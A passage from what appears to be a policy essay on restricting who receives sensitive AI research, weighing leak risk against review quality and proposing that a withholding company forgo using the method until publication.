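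The company could limit who receives the research in the way OpenAI limits access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model for finding and testing security flaws (Jungco, 2026, *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Security Testing*). OpenAI can cut off a customer who misuses the model, but nobody can take back a method from someone who has read about it. Each extra recipient makes the review better informed but also makes a leak more likely, so the list of recipients should be short.

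The company would still have a motive to abuse the rule, because it could use the method in its own products for six months while the panel kept it from competitors. To prevent this, the rule could forbid the company from using the method until it publishes. A commercial motive for withholding would then be much less likely, but the company would give up a fivefold saving while a rival might find the method and use it. Few companies would agree to that unless their rivals had signed the same rule.
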